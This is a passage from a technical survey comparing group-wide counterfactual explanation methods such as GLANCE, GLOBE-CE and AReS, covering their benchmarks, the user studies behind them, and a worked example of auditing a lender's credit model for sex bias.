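The experiments use s = 4. The problem has two goals, high coverage and low cost, with no weight to combine them, so it usually has many solutions that trade one off against the other. Choosing the best few actions is NP-hard even from a known list, so GLANCE uses a two-phase heuristic.

In the first phase, the method divides the refused people into k small clusters by their features, usually with k-means, which assigns each person to the nearest of k centres. It then runs a local counterfactual generator on each centre to get m varied actions. In the second phase, it repeatedly merges the two clusters that are closest in a combined measure of features and actions, and pools their candidate actions. When s clusters remain, it keeps the action from each cluster's pool that works for the most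 members.

For n people, d features and I rounds of k-means, the total time grows as

$$knd\,I+km\,T_{\text{CF}}+k^2(k-s)\,d+knm\,T_{\text{model}}$$

where T_CF is the time to generate one counterfactual and T_model is the time for one prediction. The second term is the important one for the computing bill. GLANCE still depends on a local generator, but calls it only for the cluster centres. With 100 clusters, ten actions per centre and 5 seconds per action, the searches take 83 minutes, compared with 14 hours for 10,000 separate applicants. Testing all 1,000 candidates on everybody adds up to 10 million predictions, as many as GLOBE-CE needed for 1,000 multipliers.

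When the search uses cluster centres, a poor result for one centre affects about 100 people. A centre can also be unlike anyone in its cluster. In the earlier example of a model that approves only people who work 30 to 50 hours, a cluster of people who work 25 and 55 hours could have a centre at 40, which the model already approves. Starting with many small clusters makes this less likely.

The merging step has a related weakness. To save time, GLANCE compares two clusters' average actions instead of their full sets of actions. A cluster whose candidates are 5 more hours and 5 fewer has an average action of zero, and so does one whose candidates are 20 more and 20 fewer, so GLANCE treats their actions as identical. Kavouras and colleagues mention an alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of actions would have to move to match the other. It would be above zero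 for these two clusters.

GLANCE picks its final actions from those a local generator proposed for the cluster centres, so it can miss good shared actions, as can any method that selects from a pool of local actions. It can find a compromise like the one between the salaried and self-employed applicants only if the generator proposes it. Asking the generator for varied actions makes this more likely.

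GLANCE's last step selects actions only by how many people they work for. In Kavouras and colleagues' example, it would choose an action that works for 100% of a cluster at an average cost of 2.3 over one that works for 98% at a cost of 1.0. They chose this rule because costs depend on the application and people can still take a lower-cost action from another cluster's list if it works for them. But in a comparison of groups, the extra cost could look like a property of the model.

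An earlier version of the GLANCE paper distinguishes implicit explanations, where everyone can use any action on the list and takes the easiest one that works, from explicit ones, where people's features determine which action they get, as in AReS or a counterfactual tree. It also includes T-GLANCE, which builds a tree for the explicit case and lets the auditor choose which features it can split on, such as sex. T-GLANCE favours splits that raise the average coverage of the two branches, and counts both branches equally whatever their size. If a split takes 10 people from a group of 1,000 and raises their coverage from 80% to 100%, while the other 990 stay at 80%, the average rises to 90% but overall coverage rises by only 0.2 percentage points. This weighting could help an auditor notice a small group, but it could also fill the tree with splits that hardly matter to most people.

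### One direction or dozens of actions

Kavouras and colleagues argue that GLOBE-CE's directions are not global explanations by their definition, because each distinct distance along a direction is a different action. On COMPAS with an XGBoost model, GLOBE-CE's default output amounts to 67 actions by this count. When they limited it to three, its coverage fell sharply and its average cost rose. They also object that a direction has no endpoint, so people don't know how far along it they have to move.

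Ley and colleagues take the opposite view. They write that people can't easily make sense of many different directions but can read a range of distances fairly easily. They show the average change along the shared direction beside a histogram of how far each person has to move along it.

I think the answer depends on who will use the explanation. A company offering training courses needs a few fixed actions, because it can't run 67 courses. An auditor who wants to know how the amount of change needed varies across people can use all 67 distances, since a histogram of 67 values is no harder to read than a histogram of three. The objection about endpoints is also weaker than it looks, because GLOBE-CE calculates each refused person's distance and the lender could tell them what it is.

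Directions are clearly better than fixed actions for measuring costs. If a fixed action reverses the decision for someone, moving in the same direction only as far as needed also reverses it, at no greater cost. The best s directions therefore cover at least as many people as the best s actions, and their average cost is no higher for the people those actions cover. Kavouras and colleagues illustrate their objection with two people for whom two actions have a lower total cost than two points along one direction, but a second direction would have removed the difference.

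Both forms can still show a bias that doesn't exist. Suppose an auditor allows one explanation per group and requires it to work for everyone in the group. In the first row below, all applicants need only more income. Everyone in group A is 10 short, while half of group B is 6 short and the other half is 14 short. In the second row, group A contains only salaried applicants, and group B is half salaried and half self-employed.

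| How the people in B differ | True average cost | One fixed action | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In how far they have to go | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 14 | A 10, B 10 |
| In which way they have to go | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 4 | A 3, B 4 |

A direction corrects the first error but not the second. Allowing group B a second action or a second direction would correct both. With real data, an auditor can check whether the gap between groups keeps shrinking as the number of explanations grows. If it does, the summary probably causes at least part of the gap.

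Amgoud and Cooper's definition is stricter than either side's because it covers every possible input. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE test their results only on the people in the data.

### Shared targets for small groups

A counterfactual explanation can also give everyone in a group the same target value, even if each person needs a different change to reach it. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* gives an example in which Tom, Mary and Joe would each have earned over $50,000 if they had worked 50 hours a week, instead of their actual 43, 40 and 22. A shared target can directly reveal a threshold in the model, which a shared change does not.

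The idea came from dairy farmers who were trying out a system that predicts udder infections. The system might predict that five similar cows would fall ill and give a different healthy cell count for each. The farmers said they would learn more about patterns of illness in the herd from one shared value.

Warren and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a model. They asked 207 people to predict whether a model would place someone's income above or below $50,000. In a training phase, participants made 40 predictions and saw the model's answer and an explanation after each, then they made another 40 without help. One set of participants saw individual counterfactuals from DiCE, another saw group counterfactuals, and a third saw group counterfactuals with a note that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. All the explanations changed two features,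 by similar amounts across conditions.

| Explanations in training | Accuracy in the test | Improvement on training |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 81.6% | 1.9 points |
| Group | 83.9% | 4.9 points |
| Group, with the note | 83.2% | 3.4 points |

The main analysis found no significant difference between the three conditions (p = 0.84), or in how much they improved (p = 0.20). Warren and colleagues also report a significant trend (p = 0.013) from individual explanations, through group ones, to group ones with the note. But average accuracy doesn't follow that order, since participants who saw the note did slightly worse than those who saw group explanations without it. Participants were already about 80% accurate during training, which left little room for any explanation to help.

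Warren and colleagues also found that participants tended to be more accurate on sets of similar cases that appeared close together. The correlation was strongest for group explanations with the note (−0.69), but with only eight sets, even that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. It was −0.43 for individual explanations and −0.38 for group explanations without the note. Showing similar cases together may therefore help auditors with either kind of explanation.

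The study measured how well people predict a model's decisions for individuals, which is a different skill from noticing that the model treats a group worse. The study also used only sets of people for whom the algorithm had found a group counterfactual. So there is little evidence that group counterfactuals can support conclusions about a whole model.

### One method for every level

Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, treat local, group-wise and global explanations as settings of a single optimisation problem. Every person n belongs to a group g(n), each group has a direction d, and each person has a multiplier:

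$$x'_n=x_n+k_n\,d_{g(n)}$$

If each person is in their own group, the explanations are local. A single group gives one direction for the whole population, as in GLOBE-CE, and setting every multiplier to 1 turns that direction into a single action for everyone. Any number of groups in between gives group-wise explanations.

The method starts with as many directions as people and adjusts the directions, multipliers and group memberships together. At first, people can partly belong to several groups, which lets the search follow gradients. Penalties then push each person towards one group, reduce the number of groups and keep the groups' directions different. This avoids clustering people before or after finding their counterfactuals. However, the gradients require a differentiable model, such as a neural network, so the method can't explain a forest.

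Furman and colleagues also penalise unrealistic counterfactuals. They train a second model to estimate how common each combination of features is among people with the desired outcome, and penalise counterfactuals whose estimate falls below a chosen level. The objective gives this penalty a weight of 10,000 and distance a weight of 1, so the method will make much larger changes when a realistic counterfactual requires them. Its distances are therefore a poor estimate of the least effort people need.

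Their experiments also allow a comparison that the GLOBE-CE benchmark left out. They ran GLOBE-CE and Wachter and colleagues' individual search on the same datasets with the same type of neural network. The table gives the average straight-line distance, with coverage in brackets where it was below 99%:

| Dataset | Wachter, one search per person | GLOBE-CE, one direction | GLANCE, one action | Furman, one direction |
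|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.68 (97%) | 0.36 |
| Law | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.45 (97%) | 0.38 |
| Moons | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.39 (68%) | 0.45 (91%) |
| Blobs | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.46 (57%) | 0.73 |

The individual searches found closer counterfactuals than GLOBE-CE on all five datasets. On HELOC, GLOBE-CE's counterfactuals were more than three times as far away. On a sixth dataset, of handwritten digits, GLOBE-CE found no valid counterfactuals, while the individual search found one for every input. Search errors can only make distances too large, so an auditor measuring the least effort people need would have got a more accurate estimate on these datasets by averaging the individual distances than by using one shared direction.

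The comparison has some weaknesses. GLOBE-CE usually uses bins to measure the size of a change, so straight-line distance may put it at a disadvantage, and using several directions would have reduced its distances. Some of the distances in the paper may also not be comparable. For T-CREx, Furman and colleagues report an average of 0.01 on Blobs with full coverage, which is hard to reconcile with 0.23 for a search that tries to minimise distance. They report averages only across everybody, so the results don't show whether a shared direction adds more distance for some groups than others.

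## Comparing the methods and checking a claim before relying on it

Most group-wide methods are published with a benchmark in which they outperform other methods. The scores depend on how many actions each method may report, which models it explains and what settings the researchers chose, so a method can do well in one paper and badly in another.

### GLANCE against its rivals

Kavouras and colleagues compared GLANCE with five alternatives on five datasets, using three types of model for each. They trained every model on five splits of the data, averaged the results, and limited each method to four actions or the nearest equivalent. This produced 72 comparisons instead of 75, because the search for counterfactual trees hadn't finished after 20 hours on the Adult data.

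GLANCE won 41 of these and lost one. A win means it did at least as well on both coverage and average cost, and better on at least one. GLANCE was better on both in 30 of its wins. In the other 11, both methods covered everybody and GLANCE had the lower average cost.

| Rival | GLANCE won | GLANCE lost | Each better on one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AReS | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Counterfactual trees | 6 | 0 | 6 |
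| Group counterfactuals (Warren and colleagues) | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| GLOBE-CE, one direction | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| GLOBE-CE, several directions | 12 | 1 | 2 |

Fast AReS was unbeaten in 14 of its 15 comparisons mainly because it helped so few people. In eight of the tests it covered less than 20% of those refused, and it never covered much more than 75%. Its average cost stayed close to 1, presumably because its rules worked for people who were near the decision boundary. Fast AReS never reached the 80% coverage that Kavouras and colleagues require to call a summary practical, while GLANCE always did.

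Kavouras and colleagues also let GLANCE stop at a lower coverage, closer to each rival's, and report that it then beat all of them. The figures in an earlier version of their paper include exceptions. On HELOC with XGBoost, GLANCE covered 82% at an average cost of 8.5, while group counterfactuals covered 78% at 5.6.

The same experiment gives an auditor a reason not to treat GLANCE's costs as the effort a model requires. On Adult with XGBoost, GLANCE could cover 97% of people at an average cost of 0.8, but its usual output covered 99.85% at an average of 6.0. The additional people can't explain the increase, since their costs would have to average about 190. GLANCE assigned people harder actions when easier ones were available, because its last step selects actions only by how many people they work for.

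The local generator that supplies GLANCE's candidates matters too. For neural networks on HELOC, Kavouras and colleagues got these results with four different generators:

| Source of candidate actions | Coverage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the three most important features | 94.0% | 2.5 |
| DiCE | 99.9% | 11.2 |
| Nearest approved people, then a search along the line to them | 99.8% | 18.9 |
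| Nearest approved people | 99.8% | 20.2 |

The last three rows have almost the same coverage, but their costs differ by a factor of nearly two. A group-wide search can therefore pass on the errors of a local generator, much as an average does.

### Why GLOBE-CE scored 93% in one paper and 47% in another

Ley and colleagues reported that one GLOBE-CE direction covered 93% of the people whom a neural network refused on HELOC. In the GLANCE benchmark, the same method on the same dataset covered 47%. The numbers after the ± signs below are standard deviations across the five splits:

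| Test | Step lengths allowed | Coverage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ley and colleagues, one split | About 1,000 | 93% | 4.3 |
| GLANCE benchmark, five splits | 4 | 47% ± 45 | 20.4 ± 24.2 |
| Earlier version, five splits | 4 | 43% ± 47 | 11.8 ± 15.9 |
| Earlier version, five splits | No limit (about 225 actions) | 84% ± 19 | 2.6 ± 1.0 |

GLOBE-CE normally moves each person only as far as necessary. With four permitted lengths, many people have to move further than they need to, and some may have no suitable length. Doubling the limit to eight lengths raised coverage only from 43% to 45%, while removing the limit raised it to 84%. The limit therefore accounts for most of the gap between 43% and the 93% reported by Ley and colleagues. Their figure comes from a single split and is well within the remaining variation.

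A standard deviation of 45 points is close to the largest possible for percentages that average 47%. GLOBE-CE must have worked for nearly everybody in some splits and hardly anybody in others, so the average is a poor description of any single run. Someone who tested only one split could have reported that the method almost always works or that it almost never does.

The limit doesn't explain every disagreement. For XGBoost on HELOC, Ley and colleagues reported 58% coverage with one direction, but Kavouras and colleagues found only 30% even without a limit, with a standard deviation of just 4 points. The models, the splits or the search settings must have differed in some way that affected coverage. The permitted costs certainly differed, since Ley and colleagues stopped at a cost of 10, whereas the GLANCE benchmark includes average costs for GLOBE-CE of more than 30 and, with several directions,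 as high as 128.

### Results under a common setup

*CEL* removes some of these differences by testing all its methods on the same datasets, splits and models. It uses 18 datasets, with five splits of each. The main results for classification show a similar trade-off at each level of explanation:

| Level | Nearly always succeeded | Found closer counterfactuals but failed more often |
|---|---|---|
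| Individual | CCHVAE, PPCEF | CADEX (on data with categorical features) |
| Subgroup | GLANCE | T-CREx |
| Whole population | GLOBE-CE, GLANCE with one group | AReS |

Short distances from AReS or T-CREx are weak evidence that people need only small changes to get a favorable prediction from a model, because the distances exclude everyone for whom the method found no change that works. A fairer comparison would measure distances only for people for whom every method found one.

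AReS did especially badly on Adult, succeeding for only 17% of people. But *CEL* describes AReS as a search for one fixed change for everybody, while the original method can return up to 20 rules for different groups. If *CEL* tested a more restricted implementation, that could account for some of the failures.

*CEL* also averages its results over logistic regression and neural networks, so a method that performs poorly only on neural networks can look moderately good on both. It doesn't report errors separately by sex or race, and leaves evaluating fairness to future work. An auditor can use the benchmark to choose a generator that usually succeeds, but still has to check whether it is equally accurate for the groups in question.

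### Whether people read the summaries correctly

The decision tree that is stricter with women but leaves refused men with higher recourse costs comes from Ley and colleagues' user study. They recruited 24 people with a background in AI and randomly assigned half to AReS summaries and half to GLOBE-CE summaries. After a short tutorial, participants looked at explanations of two models, said whether the recourses were biased and explained their answers.

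Three people in the AReS group and four in the GLOBE-CE group failed a question that checked whether they understood the concepts. After excluding them and making the groups equal in size, Ley and colleagues analysed 16 people's answers:

| Model | Summary | Reported a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | AReS | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Decision tree | GLOBE-CE | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
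| Linear classifier | AReS | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Linear classifier | GLOBE-CE | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the decision tree, the average cost was higher for men (1.9) than for women (1.2). Both groups saw the same correct rules, and from these alone it was natural to conclude that women were worse off, because the longest rule required more of women. Only the GLOBE-CE group also saw the costs and shares behind the averages.

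By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as seven correct descriptions to none would occur about 0.1% of the time if the extra information made no difference. This is strong evidence for showing costs and shares, but it isn't evidence that GLOBE-CE searches better, because the rules were identical. An AReS summary could include the same numbers.

The linear classifier did test the search, and GLOBE-CE's costs on it came close to the true minimum. For this model, Ley and colleagues added an invented group of "foreign workers" to HELOC and gave them higher recourse costs. Seven of the eight AReS users found this bias hard to describe. GLOBE-CE users also saw charts of cost and coverage, so better presentation may have helped them as much as better estimates did. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference of four correct descriptions to none about 8% of the time.

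No participant saw individual minimum costs averaged by group, although the formula for the linear model would have given those costs almost instantly. The study shows that a group-wide summary can mislead people, but not whether a good aggregate of local explanations would have done better.

Kavouras and colleagues asked 55 people, mostly PhD students and machine learning researchers, to rank three summaries: three actions from GLANCE, three from GLOBE-CE, and GLOBE-CE's default output of 58 to 526 actions. Higher rankings earned more points, and GLANCE scored 473, the default GLOBE-CE output 277, and the three-action GLOBE-CE summary 241. Participants preferred GLANCE to the default GLOBE-CE output even though the default had higher coverage and lower costs.

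In a second part of the study, participants chose between pairs of anonymous methods. When the other method was slightly better on both average coverage and average cost, 74.5% still chose GLANCE, citing its smaller variation between splits. That is a sensible reason, but the study measured which summaries people liked, and participants did not have to find a bias.

Rawal and Lakkaraju say AReS may produce false results because its settings weight coverage far above correctness or because its search for the best rules is approximate. They don't regard its summaries as concrete evidence that a model breaks a fairness rule. The same caution is reasonable for GLANCE and GLOBE-CE, since their results changed so much with the generator and the permitted step lengths.

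### Deciding what to test

Suppose a consultant tells a lender that its credit model makes it harder for women than for men to reverse a refusal. The model refused 1,800 of 6,000 male applicants and 1,400 of 4,000 female applicants. The consultant used a fast heuristic and found that refused women would have needed an average of £5,600 more income to have been approved, and refused men £4,700 more. A manager has to decide whether to sign the report. Neither the consultant nor the manager knows that the model requires £1,000 more income from a woman than from an otherwise identical man.

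"Harder for women" could mean model bias or recourse bias, and the consultant's figures are only about recourse bias. The manager also wants to know about the rule, and should write down both questions before looking at more results. Otherwise the manager could easily end up answering whichever question has the clearer number.

The rule is the easier of the two to check. The manager changes the recorded sex of all 10,000 applicants, leaves everything else the same and runs the model again:

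| Change in decision | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Refused woman, approved as a man | 200 |
| Approved man, refused as a woman | 100 |
| Refused man, approved as a woman | 0 |
| Approved woman, refused as a man | 0 |

The model uses sex, always to women's disadvantage. It refuses 35% of women and 30% of men. Without the 200 refusals that depend on sex, the women's rate would also be 30%, so the stricter rule accounts for the whole gap. The test took 10,000 extra predictions and no counterfactual search.

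It was important to include the approved applicants. In Ley and colleagues' decision tree, changing sex wouldn't reverse the decision for any of the refused women, because they all lack something the model requires of men too. The model's stricter rule for women would show up only for other applicants, such as an approved man with no savings, whom the model would refuse if he were a woman.

If the lender's model didn't take sex as an input, the manager could still compare refusal rates for men and women, first overall and then among applicants with similar finances. A gap in the overall rates would be a reason to look for proxies such as occupation, but it could also come from differences between men's and women's incomes, even if the model treats income the same way for everyone.

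### Checking the counterfactuals

To check the consultant's claim about costs, the manager draws 400 refused people at random from each group and runs both the heuristic and an exact solver on them. At 5 seconds per exact search, this takes a little over an hour. Costs are in thousands of pounds of extra income:

| Result | Refused men | Refused women |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic: coverage | 100% | 91% |
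| Heuristic: average cost | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Exact solver: coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Exact solver: average cost | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Exact solver: median cost | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Exact solver: cost exceeded by 10% of people | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The consultant got the direction of the gap wrong. Refused women need £500 less than refused men on average, with a 95% margin of about £400 if the standard deviations are £3,500 for women and £2,500 for men. The heuristic overestimated the amount needed by £200 for men and £2,100 for the women it worked for. It failed for another 36 women, who needed £9,000 on average. Leaving them out lowered the women's average and hid part of the overestimate.

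Half of the refused women need no more than £3,000, but the 10% furthest from approval need more than £9,000, compared with £8,000 for men. A lender planning to offer advice or a second review might care more about those women than about the average.

Applying the women's rule to the 400 men raises their average cost by £1,000, to £5,500. The women's average is therefore lower only because refused women tend to start closer to approval. Signing a report saying "the model is easier on women" would be as serious a mistake as signing the consultant's report.

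### Repeating the test and writing down its limits

Repeating the analysis on new applicants with the same model shows how much the result depends on who was in the sample. Retraining the model on new splits of the data shows whether the lender's way of building models tends to produce the same problem. The standard deviations in the GLANCE benchmark combine both sources of variation, because each split had its own model and its own refused people.

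Suppose the manager gets these results:

| Test | Women's average cost minus men's | Extra income required of women |
|---|---|---|
| First sample, exact solver | −£500 | £1,000 |
| Second sample, exact solver | −£400 | £1,000 |
| Second sample, another heuristic | −£500 | £1,100 |
| Five retrained models, exact solver | −£900 to +£200 | £800 to £1,200 |

The second heuristic overestimates costs by about the same amount for men and women, so its estimate of the gap between them is nearly right. The comparison with the exact solver makes this heuristic credible for this model. Agreement between two heuristics wouldn't have been enough, since both could be wrong in the same way. The lender could now use the second heuristic for routine checks and compare it with the exact solver on a new sample after each major update.

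All five retrained models require more income from women, so the lender should look for the cause in its data or training method. The difference in average cost changes sign across the five, so the manager can report it for the current model but shouldn't expect it to persist after retraining.

The manager should refuse to sign the consultant's claim and replace it with a narrower one. The new claim should say that changing only the recorded sex reverses 3% of this model's decisions, and that in each of those cases the applicant is refused only when recorded as a woman. It should add that refused women nevertheless need slightly less extra income on average than refused men to be approved. The report should give the dates of the applications, the version of the model, the solver and the definition of cost, so someone else can repeat the test.

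It should also list the questions that remain open. The manager didn't test whether occupation or postcode acts as a proxy for sex, whether the refused applicants would have repaid their loans, or whether an extra £1,000 of income is equally hard for everyone to earn. The sample of 400 women included only nine over 65, so the lender will have to sample older women separately if it wants to make a claim about them.
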